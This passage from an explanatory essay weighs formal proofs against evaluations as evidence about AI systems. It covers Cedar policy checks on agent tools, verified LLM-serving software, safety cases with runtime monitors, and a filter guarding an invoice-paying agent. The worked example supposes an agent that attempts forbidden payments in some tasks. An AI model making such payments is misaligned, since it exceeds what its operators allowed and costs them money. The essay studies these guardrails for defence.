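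Access rules are a promising place to combine proofs with evaluations. Amazon offers a service in which Cedar rules, applied outside the model, decide which tools an agent may use. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher of RAND and Byron Cook of Amazon discuss such policy checks and future guardrails for agents. Other groups are working on lower-level software. Alcides Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists a company that is formalising the low-level language of Nvidia's graphics processors so that it can prove programs for them correct, and another whose AI agent proved that a faster version of an arithmetic library is equivalent to the original.

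Keystone, the project that brought Donaldson back to formal methods, works on the software that serves language models. Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland run it with funding from Safeguarded AI, which shifted its focus to security-critical software.

The software that serves a language model answers many customers at once on the same graphics processor. To save work, it stores intermediate results for text that several requests share, processes different requests together, and scatters their data around memory in small blocks. A mistake could slow the service for everyone or let one customer's data leak into another's answer. But as Donaldson explains, the software has an unusually clean specification. A language model calculates its next token from its weights and the tokens so far, using a function that people can write down. The Keystone team wants to prove that the fast,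 complicated software computes the same function as the simple definition.

Such a proof could make evaluations more useful. A tester who examines a model on one server has to assume that customers get the same model from another, and verified serving software would support that assumption. The team will have to define "the same", because rounding might change an answer when two tokens are nearly tied, even if every component meets a sensible specification. The proof wouldn't make a dangerous model safe, because the software would serve the answer to a dangerous question as faithfully as any other.

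### A safety case that keeps the two apart

A safety case is the obvious place for a company to combine proofs, trials, audits and records. Lee and colleagues include formal methods among seven families of evidence that a safety case for an AI system can use, alongside tests, expert judgement and operational data. Certification engineers who criticise frontier safety cases object mostly to how companies write and use them. The format can include a proof as easily as a test result.

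A theorem in a safety case can be out of date even if it is still true. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect this. Their example is a robot that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A controller slows the robot when the reading passes one limit and stops it at a higher one. The researchers checked the controller's logic with one tool and calculated the probabilities of different outcomes with another. Software writes the results of the probability analysis into the safety case and updates that part of the argument whenever they change.

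They also want the case to list the assumptions behind each claim, with a monitor for each one that sensors can check. When a monitor detects a false assumption, the system reopens the claim, and staff decide whether it needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. So far they have built only the part used during design. For the invoice agent, a monitor could count the running copies of the filter. If the count reached two, the system would reopen the claim about $50,000, and the company could suspend payments until somebody fixed the problem.

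Tan's framework of October 2026 separates different kinds of support more strictly. It divides an engineering job into small units and specifies how AI may be used in each. For some units, a deterministic checker accepts or rejects the AI's output. For others, where similar tasks recur often and somebody knows the right answers, measured error rates can justify accepting the output. For the rest, a qualified person decides, an established tool does the job without AI, or the rules exclude AI.

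Tan says that these arrangements give different kinds of guarantee and refuses to rank them on one scale. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, place tests and proofs on a single scale from 0 to 10. Such a scale is useful for comparing two verifiers of the same property. It is less suitable for a whole job, where a level 10 proof about the filter can't make up for poor evidence about the invoices. Tan also distinguishes whether a checker is sound from whether the specification captures what people wanted. Recording which engineer approved a specification doesn't show that it is right.

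Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, in 17 units. An AI system wrote the program that generated the shape, which passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses were comfortably low. But the plan, fixed in advance, also required evidence that the figures would settle as the calculation used a finer grid, and there wasn't enough. The framework therefore withheld the pass and sent the question to an engineer. Tan ran this one small trial personally and doesn't claim it shows that the method makes structures safe. Still, it is encouraging that the rule held when the stresses looked good, because that is when people are most tempted to approve something without enough evidence.

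### Misplaced credit and scarce experts

A company that proves three steps of a filter correct may advertise a "verified AI agent". Customers will then trust the agent's judgement about invoices, which the proof does not cover. VIPER's buyers had a similar problem. Keles warns that people already use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

The company's own staff may also become less careful. Suppose that, because of the filter, they replace the agent with a cheaper one that attempts a forbidden payment once in 100 tasks. With a 1% chance of a flaw in the filter, the bound on the chance of a forbidden payment per task is 1 in 10,000, the same as with the old agent and no filter. If the cheaper agent is also worse at spotting false invoices, the company loses more money to them than it did before the proof.

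Supporters of combining the methods can reply that a good safety case applies "verified" to one claim rather than to the whole product, so readers can see that the separate claim about the agent's behaviour rests on trials. The company can also set the standard for the agent before adding the filter and refuse to lower that standard afterwards. These rules are sensible, but they only work on people who read the safety case, and most customers will read the advertisement instead. A regulator could reasonably forbid companies from calling a product "verified" without saying which claim was verified.

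The other objection is that proofs and evaluations compete for the same money and people. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* advises philanthropists to increase the number of formal-methods experts and how many critical systems each expert can secure, which suggests that these experts are scarce. Proofs can also slow a product down. Donaldson cites engineers at Amazon whose verified authorization engine became so brittle that problems with its proofs delayed releases.

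AI has weakened this objection by making the proofs themselves easy to produce. Keles mentions that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for a single project. Donaldson expects many more people to know enough to use formal methods, though fewer to understand them deeply. A good model is also useful for both proofs and testing. For Cedar and SPIR-V, the same description supported proofs or exhaustive searches and let testers identify wrong outputs. People who know what a system is for still have little time to spare, and evaluators need them as much as verifiers do, to design realistic trials and judge the results.

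The product bound can help a company decide how to use that time. Over a million tasks, the bound for ordinary use allows one forbidden payment, which at worst would empty the account of $2 million. The company would also expect about 500 false invoices, which at $9,000 each would cost $4.5 million. More work on the existing proof would not reduce that second loss. The company could instead evaluate and improve the agent's judgement of invoices, or extend the filter to allow payment only for invoices that match an order staff have approved. A verifier could prove that the new rule holds, and an auditor would then have to find out how easily staff approve a false order.
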